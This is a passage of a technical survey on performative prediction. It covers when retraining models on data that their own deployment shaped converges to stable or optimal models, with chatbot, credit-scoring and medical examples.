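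Cyffers, Mirrokni and Mondelli (2025), in *Optimal Regularization for Performative Learning*, work out how large the penalty should be in a similar linear model with weaker feedback, where every coefficient is below 1 in size. They judge the retrained model on data that no model has influenced, so the aim is to recover the signal itself. The best penalty is proportional to the average strength of the feedback, and it is negative when feedback works against the prediction. (The table shows the same pattern, since the limit is exactly f\* when δ = b.) The penalty removes the whole error only if the feedback is uniform and the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance. If two such features have feedback coefficients of 0.1 and 0.5, retraining without a penalty makes the first weight 11 percent too large and doubles the second. A penalty of 0.3 leaves the first 17 percent too small and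 the second 25 percent too large, so the overall error is much smaller but not zero.

### Can a penalty erase the equilibria that matter?

Anagnostides and colleagues object that extra regularization can eliminate desirable equilibria. Hardt does not discuss this objection, but the analysis implies an answer. Retraining with the penalty converges to a point that keeps the direction of the signal, and the developer can calculate the unpenalized stable point from the course of retraining.

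Hardt calls this calculation two-step decoding. In the example, the first three models are 0, f\*/7 and 10f\*/49. The first change is f\*/7 and the second is 3f\*/49, which is 3/7 of the first. Multiplying this ratio by 1 + δ = 7 gives b = 3. The update rule then gives the signal, and from the signal and b the developer can calculate the stable point, −0.5f\*. The developer needs only three successive models and does not have to wait for convergence. However, the signal and the feedback must stay the same over the two rounds, because otherwise the changes between models reflect drift as well as feedback. Three successive chatbot releases with the same reward, the same rules and an unchanged public would be hard to find. Where b is above 1, the decoded stable point ranks everything backwards, so the developer would do better to use the decoded signal.

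The answer is complete for the linear model, which has at most one stable point to lose. But reactions to a chatbot are bounded, because at most all users can prefer a given answer. Let θ be the predicted lead of a chatty style over a terse one, from −1, when everyone prefers the terse style, to +1. Suppose users come to like the style they are given, so that the actual lead is 0.2 + 3θ, cut off at −1 and +1. Without a penalty, there are stable points at −1 and +1, where users have fully adapted to one style, and the starting point determines which one retraining reaches. There is also a stable point at −0.1, but retraining moves away from it. With a penalty of δ = 3, retraining converges to 0.2 from every start, and the stable points at −1 and +1 disappear. Two-step decoding near 0.2 gives b = 3, a signal of 0.2 and a stable point of −0.1, which retraining would never have reached.

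So the objection holds once the response levels off, but whether the developer should mind is less clear. The penalized limit of 0.2 equals the chatty style's lead before users adapted, and someone who wants to serve those original preferences would choose it over either of the lost equilibria.

### Keeping only the direction

If only the ranking matters, the developer can drop the penalty and rescale each new model to a fixed length before deploying it. The length of a model here is the root mean square of its predictions over a fixed reference population. If zₜ is the deployed model and f\* also has length 1, the next one is

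zₜ₊₁ = (a f\* + b zₜ) / (length of a f\* + b zₜ)

Each round adds a little of the signal, and rescaling keeps the model's own contribution from growing. Hardt proves that, for any positive b, the tangent of half the angle between the model and the signal shrinks by at least a fraction b/(a + b) each round, unless the first model points in exactly the opposite direction from the signal. Suppose clicks are 90 percent due to the model's own ranking and 10 percent due to quality. A ranking that starts out unrelated to quality, at a right angle to it, is within 38 degrees of quality after ten rounds and within 5 degrees after thirty.

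Rescaling is more fragile than a penalty when the strength of feedback differs between qualities. Hardt's extension to that case requires the feedback in every other direction to be weaker than a + b, the combined pull towards the signal. Suppose the signal is accuracy, with a = 1 and b = 3, and flattery has a feedback coefficient of 5 but no signal of its own. A trace of flattery in the starting model then grows by a factor of 5/4 per round at first, and the model settles at 0.87 parts flattery to 0.5 parts accuracy. With a penalty of δ = 6 instead of rescaling, the flattery would shrink to 5/7 of its previous size each round and eventually vanish.

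Neither method works without a signal that the model cannot move. If a is zero, the penalty drives all predictions to zero, and rescaling never changes the first model. The theory assumes an answer to the empirical question of whether users' ratings contain such a signal.

The signal and feedback may instead vary from round to round. If |b| stays below 1 + δ by a fixed margin, two developers who start with different models but face the same changes end up with the same sequence of models. The models converge if the changes die out and follow a cycle if the changes repeat in one. For a chatbot whose users and rules keep changing, this is a weaker kind of settling, because the models keep changing even after the starting model no longer affects them.

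### Answer probabilities

Hardt extends the update rule to models that produce probabilities, as chatbots do. A softmax model gives each option a score, exponentiates the scores, and divides each result by the total to get probabilities. Log loss is lowest when these probabilities match the frequencies in the data. So if the frequencies are the softmax of s + b h, where h is the deployed model's scores and s is a fixed signal, the best new scores are s + b h. The rule is the same as before, although the response is no longer linear in the probabilities.

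The filter from the earlier example with answers A and B has this form. It multiplied the odds of A by 1.5 in every round, which adds log 1.5, or about 0.41, to the log-odds. The signal is therefore 0.41 and the feedback coefficient is 1, the only value at which no stable point exists. The scores grow without limit, and the probability of A approaches 100 percent although the filter favours A by only 60 to 40, so retraining preserves the direction of the signal but not its size. Hardt states the softmax result without a penalty, so convergence from every starting point requires b to lie between −1 and 1, and the claim about arbitrarily strong feedback does not extend to this case.

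### Real text and model-generated text

The same reasoning applies to language models that train partly on text from their predecessors. A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word, from the context. Let P\* be the distribution of next tokens in real text and Pₜ that of the current model. If a share λ of the new training data comes from the current model and the rest is real, the next tokens in the data follow (1 − λ)P\* + λPₜ. An exact fit reproduces this distribution, so

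Pₜ₊₁ − P\* = λ (Pₜ − P\*)

Real text is the stable signal, and λ is the feedback coefficient. After t rounds of retraining, a fraction λᵗ of the original gap remains. If 90 percent of the data is model-generated (λ = 0.9), 35 percent of the gap remains after ten rounds and 10 percent after about 22.

The gap still closes if the share of real text shrinks over time, provided that the shares add up to infinity. If they are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the gap after t rounds is 1/(t + 1) of the original, which goes to zero. If they are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the gap only shrinks toward half its original size. With no real text at all, the model stays where it is, but only if the data is unlimited. In a finite sample, rare phrasings can drop out by chance, and without real text they don't return. Hardt cites earlier studies in which models trained repeatedly on generated text degenerated, and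 others in which real data prevented this.

Developers often keep their old data, which greatly slows convergence. Suppose each round adds r units of real text and g units of model-generated text to a pool that keeps everything. The current model already matches the pool, so adding its own text changes nothing, and only the real text moves the next model. But the r units added each round are a shrinking share of the pool. Hardt shows that the gap between the model and the real text distribution after t rounds falls roughly as t to the power −r/(r + g). If a pool starts with ten units and gains one real and nine generated units per round, 81 percent of the gap is left after ten rounds and 66 percent after a hundred. If the developer had discarded the old data each time, less than 0.01 percent would be left after a hundred rounds. Slow convergence does no harm if the first model was already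 right.

These propositions cover model-generated text that enters the training data unfiltered, but chatbot developers select which text to include. Suppose real text has answers A and B equally often, and 90 percent of the training data are the chatbot's own answers that passed the filter described earlier. Retraining still converges, but to a chatbot that answers A 87 percent of the time. The 10 percent of real text keeps that share from reaching 100 percent without bringing it back to 50 percent. So when logs are filtered, a steady supply of real data gives more support to the claim that retraining settles than to the claim that it settles on the real distribution.

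### Regret and stable mixtures

Farina and Perdomo use a concept from online learning, where a learner picks a model θₜ in each round and only afterwards finds out that round's loss function ℓₜ. The loss may depend on the model picked. *Regret* compares the learner's total loss with that of the best single model in hindsight:

Regret_T = (sum of ℓₜ(θₜ) over T rounds) − (lowest sum of ℓₜ(θ) that any one θ achieves)

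A no-regret learner's regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T, whatever the losses, so its average regret per round goes to zero. Such learners exist for convex losses, even against an opponent who sees each model before choosing the loss. A population that reacts to a deployed model is no harder for the learner to handle than such an opponent.

A mixture is a probability distribution over models. For each case, the developer draws a model at random from the mixture, uses it, and records the result. The mixture is *performatively stable* if no single model would have had a lower average loss on the pooled records. The theorem is that if a deterministic no-regret learner trains on one fresh example from each model it deploys, the uniform mixture of its T successive models is performatively stable in expectation, up to an error of Regret_T/T.

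The proof compares the lottery with any fixed model θ′. Under the lottery, each of θ₁ to θ_T handles an equal share of the cases, so the pooled data are an equal mixture of D(θ₁) to D(θ_T). The learner has already seen one example from each of these distributions. The difference in expected loss between the lottery and θ′ on the pooled data equals the difference on those examples, plus sampling errors. The sampling errors average zero because, given everything before round t, the example from that round is a fair draw from D(θₜ). The remaining term, the learner's loss minus that of θ′ on the same examples, is at most the regret. No step compares D(θ) for one model with D(θ) for another, so it does not matter how sharply the data change between them.

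The threshold example from the first section shows the effect. In that example, the outcome is 1 if the forecast is at most 1/2 and 0 otherwise. When the developer retrained on only the latest data, the forecast alternated between 0 and 1. If the developer instead keeps all past data, each forecast is the average of all earlier outcomes.

| Round | Forecast | Outcome | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
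| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 2/3 | 0 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 6 | 3/5 | 0 | 0.36 |

The outcomes still alternate, but the forecasts approach 1/2 from above. The best fixed forecast in hindsight is 1/2, with a loss of 0.25 per round. The average regret is 0.30 after six rounds and 0.025 after a hundred. It stays at 0.75 for the developer who uses only the latest data, so the theorem does not apply to every way of retraining. The theorem applies to retraining on all past data when the loss on each example is strongly convex, and to small gradient steps when the loss is only convex.

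The changes in the forecasts shrink because each new outcome counts for less in the average. The population still reacts as strongly as before, though a developer watching the forecasts might conclude that it had stopped reacting. The limit of 1/2 is still not a stable model.

Farina and Perdomo extend the theorem to data that depend on every model deployed so far, which suits users who form lasting habits. The extended theorem guarantees that no fixed model would have done better on the data that the whole sequence of models produced. Farina and Perdomo also show that if any number of developers share a population and each runs a no-regret learner, a random draw from their joint history is stable for all of them. This would cover people who use several companies' chatbots.

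### What the mixtures require

The guarantee can be loose when there are few releases. For gradient descent on convex losses, the error is at most 1.5GD/√T after T releases, where G bounds the gradients and D is the greatest distance between two permitted models. GD is also an upper bound on how much two models' losses can differ on any example. After 36 releases, the lottery is therefore stable to within a quarter of that bound, and reaching 1 percent takes 22,500 releases. The theorem also assumes one update per release. The paper leaves open whether gradient descent still works when the developer makes many updates between releases, as most chatbot developers do.

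Farina and Perdomo show in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) that a different procedure needs fewer deployments when the target error is very small. Each deployment lets the developer rule out a large part of the remaining parameter space, and the number of deployments grows roughly as d log(1/error), where d is the number of parameters. They prove that no method can do much better at high accuracy. A network with billions of parameters would therefore need far more deployments than the few dozen a year made by the kind of platform they have in mind. The procedure is a deliberate search, so it gives no reason to expect that ordinary retraining would settle by itself.

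Convexity is a more basic obstacle, since a neural network's loss is not convex in its weights. In the same follow-up, Farina and Perdomo give an example in which no lottery is even approximately stable. The model θ lies between 0 and 1, the outcome y equals the deployed θ, and the loss is 1 − (y − θ)², which falls as the model gets further from the outcome. Every deployed model therefore has a loss of 1, the worst possible, on the data it produces. But on the pooled data from any lottery, either θ = 0 or θ = 1 has an average loss of at most 3/4, so there is always a better model. The loss is contrived, but the example rules out a stability theorem that covers all non-convex losses.

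There is also no general no-regret learner for non-convex losses that would fit the theorem. *Distributed Online Non-convex Optimization with Composite Regret* (2022) restates a result of Suggala and Netrapalli that no deterministic learner can drive average regret to zero on every sequence of non-convex losses. A randomized learner can, and the method in *Online Non-Convex Learning* (2019) has average regret that falls as 1/√T if it has a subroutine that solves each non-convex training problem. But randomizing helps only when the loss is fixed before the model is drawn, and users react to the model that was drawn.

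*Provable Regret Bounds for Deep Online Learning and Control* (2021) proves a no-regret guarantee for deep networks trained by gradient descent, provided the weights stay within a small distance of their starting values. That distance shrinks as the network gets wider. Light fine-tuning of a very large model might come close to meeting this condition, but full post-training of a chatbot for each release probably does not. No one has proved a no-regret guarantee for deep networks in general.

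Finally, developers do not deploy these lotteries. A company may run two versions side by side during a trial, but it then moves everyone to one of them, whereas the lottery in the theorem serves every past version with equal probability, including the first. Farina and Perdomo prove that, under the classical conditions with ρ at most 1, the developer can average the parameters of all the models in a lottery and deploy the result as a single stable model, provided that the lottery meets a slightly stricter definition of stability. This works even at ρ = 1, where the classical theorem gives no guarantee. When ρ is above 1, averaging can fail, and finding any single stable model may be computationally intractable. In the threshold example, the forecasts in a nearly stable lottery average to a single number near 1/2, and deploying that number produces either all ones or all zeros.

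## The view that the guarantee does not carry over

Hardt's penalty and the lotteries of Farina and Perdomo both replace the classical theorem. A more sceptical view is that the theorem does not apply to language models at all. It bounds the distance between one set of parameters and the next, and a neural network's loss does not meet the conditions for that bound. The first condition it fails is strong convexity. Without a positive curvature γ, the ratio ρ = εβ/γ is undefined, so measuring users' responses could not show that it is below 1.

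### Many sets of weights, one set of answers

Even a network with only two weights, u and v, can have a loss that is not convex. If the network multiplies its input by u and the result by v, it predicts uv for an input of 1. When the correct answer is 1, the squared loss is (uv − 1)², which is zero everywhere on the curve uv = 1. A strongly convex loss has only one lowest point, so this loss is not strongly convex. It is not convex either, because it is 0 at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) but 1 at (0, 0), halfway between them.

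Larger networks have far more sets of weights that give the same answers, since their internal units can be reordered without changing the output. For a layer of 1,000 units, the number of possible orders has more than 2,500 digits. The minimum a developer reaches depends on the starting weights and the order of the training data. Li and Wai (2024) point out in *Stochastic Optimization Schemes for Performative Prediction with Nonconvex Loss* that the retraining map G is not well defined in this case, because many values of θ may minimize the average loss.

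The bound therefore fails even without feedback. Suppose users ignore the model, so ε = 0. Under the classical theorem, every retraining run would end at the same parameters. But two runs of the two-weight network can end at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), which are 2.8 apart and make identical predictions.

Developers usually train with weight decay, a penalty on large weights like the one that worked for credit scoring. The credit-scoring loss was at worst flat in some directions, but this network's loss has negative curvature in places, which the penalty must outweigh to make the loss convex. Adding 0.1(u² + v²) to the loss reduces the curve of minima to two points, u = v = 0.95 and u = v = −0.95, with a hump between them. To leave only one minimum, the developer has to raise the factor from 0.1 to at least 1, which puts the minimum at u = v = 0, where the network predicts zero for every input. Even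 then, the loss is not convex for large weights.

Weight decay does help locally. Near u = v = 0.95, the loss curves upwards in every direction, with a curvature of at least 0.4, whereas without the penalty it is flat along the curve of minima. A developer who starts each retraining from the latest weights might stay near one minimum, and the classical proof would work as long as every refit stayed in the region where the loss curves upwards. But the developer would need to know the size of that region and the smallest curvature of the loss there, across billions of directions.

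### Measuring models by their predictions

Users respond to a model's answers, not its weights, so *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel, 2023) lets the data depend on the prediction function f instead of the parameters. This helps with the two-weight network, whose loss (p − 1)² is strongly convex in the prediction p = uv. The weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) also count as the same model.

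They measure the distance between two models, ‖f − f′‖, as the root mean square difference between their predictions on the data as they were before any deployment. Their first assumption limits how strongly the data respond:

χ²(D(f′), D(f)) ≤ s ‖f − f′‖²

The chi-squared divergence χ² adds up (p′(z) − p(z))²/p(z) over all possible examples z, where p and p′ are the frequencies under the old and new models. The divergence is 0.04 if one of two equally common kinds of example rises to 60 percent, and infinite if the new model produces an example that the old one never produced. The constant s has the same role as ε but is in different units.

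The second assumption holds if no deployment makes any kind of input more than C times rarer than it was originally. The other two concern the loss as a function of the prediction: its curvature must be at least γ, and its slope at most M. One round of retraining then multiplies the distance between any two models by at most

√(Cs) × M/γ

If this factor is below 1, retraining converges to a single set of stable predictions, though the weights behind them may still differ.

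This version also requires that averaging two permitted models' predictions gives another permitted model, which is generally false for networks of a fixed size. Mofakhami and colleagues have a second result for such networks, limited to squared loss. If the network can always come within κ of the best possible predictor, and the factor is below 1/2, retraining converges to within a distance proportional to κ of the stable predictor. κ can be small for a large network, but as Li and Wai note, the developer must still solve a non-convex training problem exactly in every round.

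The switch to chi-squared divergence matters because retraining can cycle forever even when the earth mover's distance between datasets is tiny. In a counterexample by Mofakhami and colleagues, each model is a slope m between 1 and 3, and deploying it moves every input to a point proportional to m. The best next slope is 3.75/m, so retraining alternates forever between 1.5 and 2.5. The inputs may move by an arbitrarily small amount, which keeps the earth mover's distance between the two datasets small. But the datasets have no examples in common, so the chi-squared divergence is infinite.

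The experiment used an adapted version of Perdomo and colleagues' credit-scoring simulator and a network with six hidden units. The simulated bank rejects an applicant with probability f + δ, where f is the predicted risk, scaled to lie between 0 and 1 − δ. A rejected applicant returns with the easily changed features replaced by those of another applicant chosen at random. For this rule, s and C are both 1/δ, M is 1 − δ and γ is 1, so the factor is (1 − δ)/δ. For networks, twice this factor must be below 1.

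| δ | Lowest chance of rejection | Factor | Twice the factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 90% | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| 0.7 | 70% | 0.43 | 0.86 |
| 0.4 | 40% | 1.5 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 10% | 9 | 18 |

Retraining converged at δ = 0.9 and 0.7, as expected. However, the guarantee for networks needs δ above 2/3, and the bank then rejects every applicant with probability at least 2/3, whatever the model predicts. The theorem does not require the loss to be convex in the weights, but in this example it applies only when the bank's model has limited influence on who is rejected.

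### Does next-token training fit?

Squared error on a number between 0 and 1 fits these assumptions well. Language models instead train on cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. With a vocabulary of two tokens, the "prediction" in the theorem can be either p or the score that determines it, log[p/(1 − p)].

| Probability of the recorded token | Slope in p | Curvature in p | Slope in the score | Curvature in the score |
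|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.02 | 0.01 | 0.0099 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 10,000 | 0.99 | 0.0099 |

Each choice of variable violates one assumption. If the loss is written as a function of p, its curvature is at least 1, but its slope 1/p has no upper limit, so no finite bound M exists. If it is written as a function of the score, its slope stays below 1, but its curvature p(1 − p) vanishes as p approaches 0 or 1, so the strong convexity constant γ is zero.

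A developer could force all probabilities to stay between c and 1 − c. M/γ would then be (1 − c)²/c for probabilities and 1/c for scores. At c = 0.01 these are 98 and 100, so retraining is guaranteed to converge only if √(Cs) is below about 0.01. Real vocabularies have tens of thousands of tokens, most of which have probabilities far below 0.01 in any given context. If c is one in a million, the guarantee requires √(Cs) to be below about one in a million. A larger vocabulary also brings back flat directions, since moving probability from one wrong token to another leaves the loss on that example unchanged.

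The limit on s is just as hard to meet if the chatbot's own answers are part of the data, because small differences per token compound into a very large change in the data, as measured by chi-squared divergence. Suppose the chi-squared divergence between two versions' next-token probabilities is 0.01 in every context. For a whole answer, 1 + χ² is the product of the per-token values of 1 + χ², so after 500 tokens it is 1.01 to the power 500, or about 145. The squared distance between the two versions' predictions is at most 0.01, so s is at least 14,000 and √(Cs) is at least 120.

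The theorem therefore does not cover chatbots trained this way, because their loss lacks the curvature it requires. They may still converge, since the theorem's conditions are sufficient but not necessary. The earlier example of a language model trained partly on its predecessor's text uses the same loss and converges, because an exact fit copies the frequencies in the data however little the loss curves.

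### Older data and weaker targets

Later work has loosened the conditions somewhat. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* measures the distance between models on the data that the deployed model produces, instead of on the original data. This removes C from the factor, leaving √s × M/γ. In the credit example, the quantity under the square root then grows as δ^(−3/2) instead of δ^(−2) as δ shrinks. As under the classical conditions, developers who train only on the latest round cannot get a better factor.

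Training on the average of the last two rounds does better, and when C is close to 1, retraining converges for factors up to 2/√3, or about 1.155. The proof also works for longer averages, but the limit it gives is highest for two rounds. Under the classical conditions, there are problems for which no weighting of past rounds shrinks the error faster than by a factor of ρ/2 per round. At ρ = 0.9, a developer using older data might at best cut the error to 45 percent of its previous value each round, instead of 90 percent.

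In the paper's credit-scoring simulations, using two rounds of data instead of one almost halved the change in loss that each deployment caused, at least in the early rounds. Lengthening the window further brought smaller and smaller gains. Chatbot developers who keep old comparisons, as Meta does for its reward models, may get some of this benefit without intending to. Raising the limit from 1 to 1.155 would matter only to a developer already close to it.

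Li and Wai look for stationary models instead of stable ones. A model is stationary if the average gradient on its own data is zero or nearly zero, but it need not be stable. For example, the two-weight network at u = v = 0 is stationary because a small change in either weight alone has no effect, yet its loss is 1 and much better models exist.

The guarantee for this weaker target requires neither convexity nor a limit on ρ. It assumes that the gradient changes smoothly with the weights, that its noise is limited, and that the loss is bounded or changes at a bounded rate with the data. With one gradient step per deployment, the average squared gradient falls in proportion to 1/√T over T steps, down to a floor that depends on the sensitivity and the noise. If the developer takes many steps between deployments, which is closer to how chatbot developers work, the floor drops from order ε to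 order ε² but doesn't reach zero. Plain cross-entropy is unbounded, so the bounded-loss version also requires a lower limit on the model's probabilities.

*SPRINT-SVRG* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) stops gradient noise from adding to the error that remains however long training runs, and speeds up convergence to order 1/T. It periodically computes the exact gradient over the whole population and uses it to correct the noisy steps in between. The method still converges only to a neighbourhood of a stationary model, and an exact gradient over all of a chatbot's users would take a lot of computation.

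The experiments are small compared with a chatbot. Li and Wai trained a network with 3,421 weights on 4,601 emails while simulated spammers edited their messages to get past it. The network came close to a stationary point at every strength of response they tried, which they suspect was due to how they simulated the spammers. Demirel, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Adjusting Pretrained Backbones for Performativity*, used large pretrained vision and language models, and called the result a first baseline for performativity in deep learning. They also simulated the feedback, by changing how often each class of example appeared in the next dataset. This is very different from the feedback a chatbot gets, where users respond to what it writes.

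### Strong feedback and computational hardness

Finding a stable model can be hard even with a strongly convex loss. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that the problem becomes PPAD-complete as soon as ρ passes 1. PPAD is a class of search problems in which a solution must exist but may be very hard to find.

A problem in PPAD is like finding the end of a path through a building with an astronomical number of rooms. Every door is one-way, and each room has at most one door in and one door out. Someone who starts in a room with only a door out must eventually reach an end, because the number of rooms is finite and the path can never re-enter a room. But the walk may take a number of steps exponential in the length of the building's description. A fast method for any PPAD-complete problem would give a fast method for every problem in the class. Another PPAD-complete problem is finding a Nash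 equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player can gain by departing alone. Most researchers doubt that a fast method exists, though nobody has proved that there is none.

The change at ρ = 1 is abrupt. Let τ be the instability that the developer tolerates, measured as the largest fall in loss that the gradient at the current model predicts for a move to any other permitted model. Hard problems exist with ρ no higher than 1 + τ/0.0147, which is about 1.07 for τ = 0.001 and 1.007 for τ = 0.0001. Fast methods still exist when ρ is slightly above 1. One by Anagnostides and colleagues works if ρ exceeds 1 by no more than about τ⁴. Another, by Diakonikolas, allows ρ to exceed 1 by about τ but takes much longer when τ is small.

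The hard problems can be stated simply. The loss is ½‖θ − z‖², the data z are a linear function of the deployed θ plus a constant, and each parameter must lie between 0 and 1. Finding a stable model would require only solving a set of linear equations if the parameters had no limits, but with these limits each parameter of the stable model may be at 0, at 1 or in between, so 100 parameters have 3¹⁰⁰ (about 5 × 10⁴⁷) possible combinations.

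In these problems, each refit returns the deployed model with a small correction. Only the corrections carry information about where the stable model lies, and following them can mean circling without reaching it. A chatbot trained on its own filtered answers is similar, since only the filter makes a refit differ from the current version. The chatbot's problem isn't necessarily hard, though, because its corrections may all point the same way, as in the example with answers A and B.

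Anagnostides and colleagues also prove a limit that does not depend on any unproven assumption about computation. It applies to methods that can learn about the population only by choosing a model, retraining on the resulting data and looking at the outcome. On some problems, the number of retrainings such a method needs grows exponentially with the number of parameters, even if ρ is only slightly above 1 and the developer accepts a fixed error. The population's responses in these problems are more complicated than linear ones. A developer could work out a linear response from one more deployment than there are parameters, and only the calculation would remain hard.

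Both results concern the worst case. They rule out, or make very unlikely, a fast method that works for every population with ρ above 1, so there is little reason to expect a general theorem that retraining quickly reaches a single stable model under strong feedback. This limit does not apply to stable mixtures, which do not have to settle on one model. Nor do the results predict what a particular chatbot will do, since specific cases can be easier than the worst case. Nash equilibria, for example, are equally hard to find in general but easy to find in two-player games where one player's gain is the other's loss, because such games have extra structure. In Perdomo and colleagues' simulation of a bank, retraining likewise reached a stable model at sensitivities far beyond the guarantee.

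Users' reactions may also have structure that makes a stable model easier to find. The best-studied kind of reaction is strategic classification, in which people alter their features at a cost to get a better decision, as the loan applicants do. Anagnostides and colleagues prove hardness there only if the decision-maker can also change those costs. The question is still open for the standard version, in which the costs are fixed, and they suspect that finding a stable model may be easier in that case.

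## The view that a stable model can still be a bad one

Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic argue in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that convergence is the wrong goal, whereas both views so far accept that goal and disagree about whether retraining reaches it. A developer who only retrains would never find out whether a different model would do far better on the data it produced itself.

### How far apart stable and optimal models can be

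Perdomo and colleagues had offered some reassurance on this point. They proved that every stable model θ_PS lies close to every optimal model θ_PO if the loss is strongly convex and the data respond weakly:

‖θ_PO − θ_PS‖ ≤ 2Lε/γ

Here L is the most that a model's loss can change when an example moves by one unit. (β, by contrast, limits the change in the gradient.)

To prove the bound, let d be the distance between the two models. On the stable model's data, strong convexity makes the optimal model's loss at least γd²/2 higher than the stable model's. The optimal model's loss on its own data is no higher than the stable model's loss on the stable model's data. The optimal model's loss is therefore at least γd²/2 higher on the stable model's data than on its own. But the change of data can raise its loss by at most Lεd, so γd²/2 ≤ Lεd, which gives d ≤ 2Lε/γ.

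When ε is zero the two models coincide, and in the coin example they are only 0.028 apart. But L often grows with the range of models the developer allows, and the bound can then be wider than the range itself. A neural network's loss is not strongly convex in its weights, so there is no positive γ and the bound does not apply.

Miller and colleagues give an example in which the only stable model has the highest performative risk. Every data point is z = εθ, and the loss is −βθz + γθ²/2. Suppose θ is the effort a tutor puts into lessons, from 0 to 10, and z is the effort the students put in. Let β = γ = 1, so that the loss is the burden of the tutor's effort, θ²/2, minus the value of the lessons, θz. Let ε = 0.75, so that the students put in three-quarters as much effort as the tutor. Retraining treats z as fixed, and the loss is then lowest at θ = z.

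| Release | Tutor's effort θ | Students' effort z | Loss | Loss the next model would have on the same data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 7.5 | −25 | −28.1 |
| 1 | 7.5 | 5.63 | −14.1 | −15.8 |
| 2 | 5.63 | 4.22 | −7.9 | −8.9 |
| 3 | 4.22 | 3.16 | −4.4 | −5.0 |

A negative loss is a gain. Each refit looks like an improvement on the current data, but when the tutor does less, the students do less too, and the gain shrinks. Retraining converges to zero effort from both tutor and students, with a loss of 0, even though the tutor started with the optimal model. The bound doesn't rule this out, because L is 10 and 2Lε/γ is 15, which is more than the whole range of θ.

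In general, retraining in this example multiplies θ by ρ = εβ/γ each round, and the performative risk is (γ/2 − εβ)θ². The outcome depends on the strength of the response:

- If ε is below γ/(2β), the tutor's effort costs more than it brings back, so zero effort is both stable and optimal.
- If ε is between γ/(2β) and γ/β, retraining still converges to zero effort, which now has the highest risk of any permitted model.
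- If ε is above γ/β, the classical guarantee no longer applies. From any positive start, retraining raises the effort until it reaches the limit of 10, which is the optimal model.

So for half the values of ρ that the convergence theorem covers, the theorem guarantees that retraining ends at the worst model. The gap also has no upper limit, because it grows with the square of the permitted range of efforts. If efforts could go up to 100, the gap would be 2,500 instead of 25.

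The lower threshold matters beyond this example because Miller and colleagues prove that the performative risk is convex whenever ε is at most γ/(2β), provided the population meets one extra condition. Any given model must do at least as well on the data that result from deploying an average of two models as on the pooled data from deploying each of the two. A developer can then find the optimum by trying small changes and keeping those that help. For some populations, such as those whose data shift in proportion to the parameters, the risk can be convex no matter how strong the feedback is.

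Forecasts that are correct on average can also be the worst available. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) gives an example in which an event is one percentage point more likely than forecast if the forecast is at most 50 percent, and one point less likely if the forecast is higher. A forecaster who picks at random between 50 percent and a slightly higher number is right on average, and this mixture is stable. Its squared error is about 1/4, the highest any forecast could have. A forecast of 0 would make the event happen 1 percent of the time, for an error of 0.01. The stable lotteries of Farina and Perdomo are therefore not guaranteed to be good, although in their threshold example the lottery's limit happens to be optimal.

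### Learning and steering

For a chatbot scored by ratings, let the loss be minus the approval rate. The performatively optimal chatbot is then the one with the highest approval rate after users have got used to it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split the performative risk of a model θ that replaces a model φ into two parts:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

Risk(θ, D(φ)) is the average loss of θ on the data that φ produced. A developer can lower this first term by *learning*, which means fitting the population as it is, and can lower the term in brackets by *steering*, which means changing the population to suit the model better. For a chatbot, the population is the users, including what they ask and how they rate the answers, because the answers always come from the model.

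Suppose a developer can choose between a cautious chatbot, which points out users' mistakes, and an agreeable one. These approval rates are invented:

| | Approve of cautious answers | Approve of agreeable answers |
|---|---|---|
| Users accustomed to the cautious chatbot | 70% | 65% |
| Users accustomed to the agreeable chatbot | 50% | 80% |

Both chatbots are stable, since each gets the higher rating from the users it has shaped, but only the agreeable one is optimal. Replacing the cautious chatbot with the agreeable one lowers the rating by 5 points at first, while users still have their old habits, and then raises it by 15 as they adapt. A developer who optimized for current users would therefore keep the cautious chatbot, even though switching would lower performative risk.

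Steering isn't always bad for people. For example, a chatbot could raise its ratings partly by teaching its users to ask clearer questions. But Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, warn that a video platform could steer viewers with addictive recommendations, or reward creators for making their videos more predictable.

Hardt and colleagues define a firm's *performative power*, P, as the largest average change in people's data that any permitted change to its system could cause. A firm that simply trains on existing data has a performative risk at most 4LP above the optimum, so a firm with little power has little to gain from steering. In their model of a market, many firms that share users evenly and have the same loss end up near a stable point, whereas colluding firms would choose the optimal one. In the chatbot example, a company with a tenth of the market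 might get only 1.5 points, a tenth of the gain from changed habits, but would still bear the initial loss of 5. But competition would not bring back the cautious chatbot once users were used to the agreeable one, because the agreeable chatbot is also a stable point. Hardt and colleagues also find that personalization increases a firm's power, which is relevant to chatbots that adapt to each user.

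### What the loss leaves out

Suppose the cautious chatbot answers correctly 90 percent of the time and the agreeable one 70 percent. This difference doesn't affect which chatbot is stable or which is optimal, because both properties are defined only in terms of the loss, which here depends only on approval.

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) uses a medical example to show that a model can be stable, optimal and harmful at once. A hospital has been giving radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer and wants to spare some the side effects. It uses the growth rate of each patient's tumour to predict their chance of surviving six months, and treats only those with good prospects, whose tumours grow slowly. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, so the hospital withdraws treatment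 from the patients who benefit.

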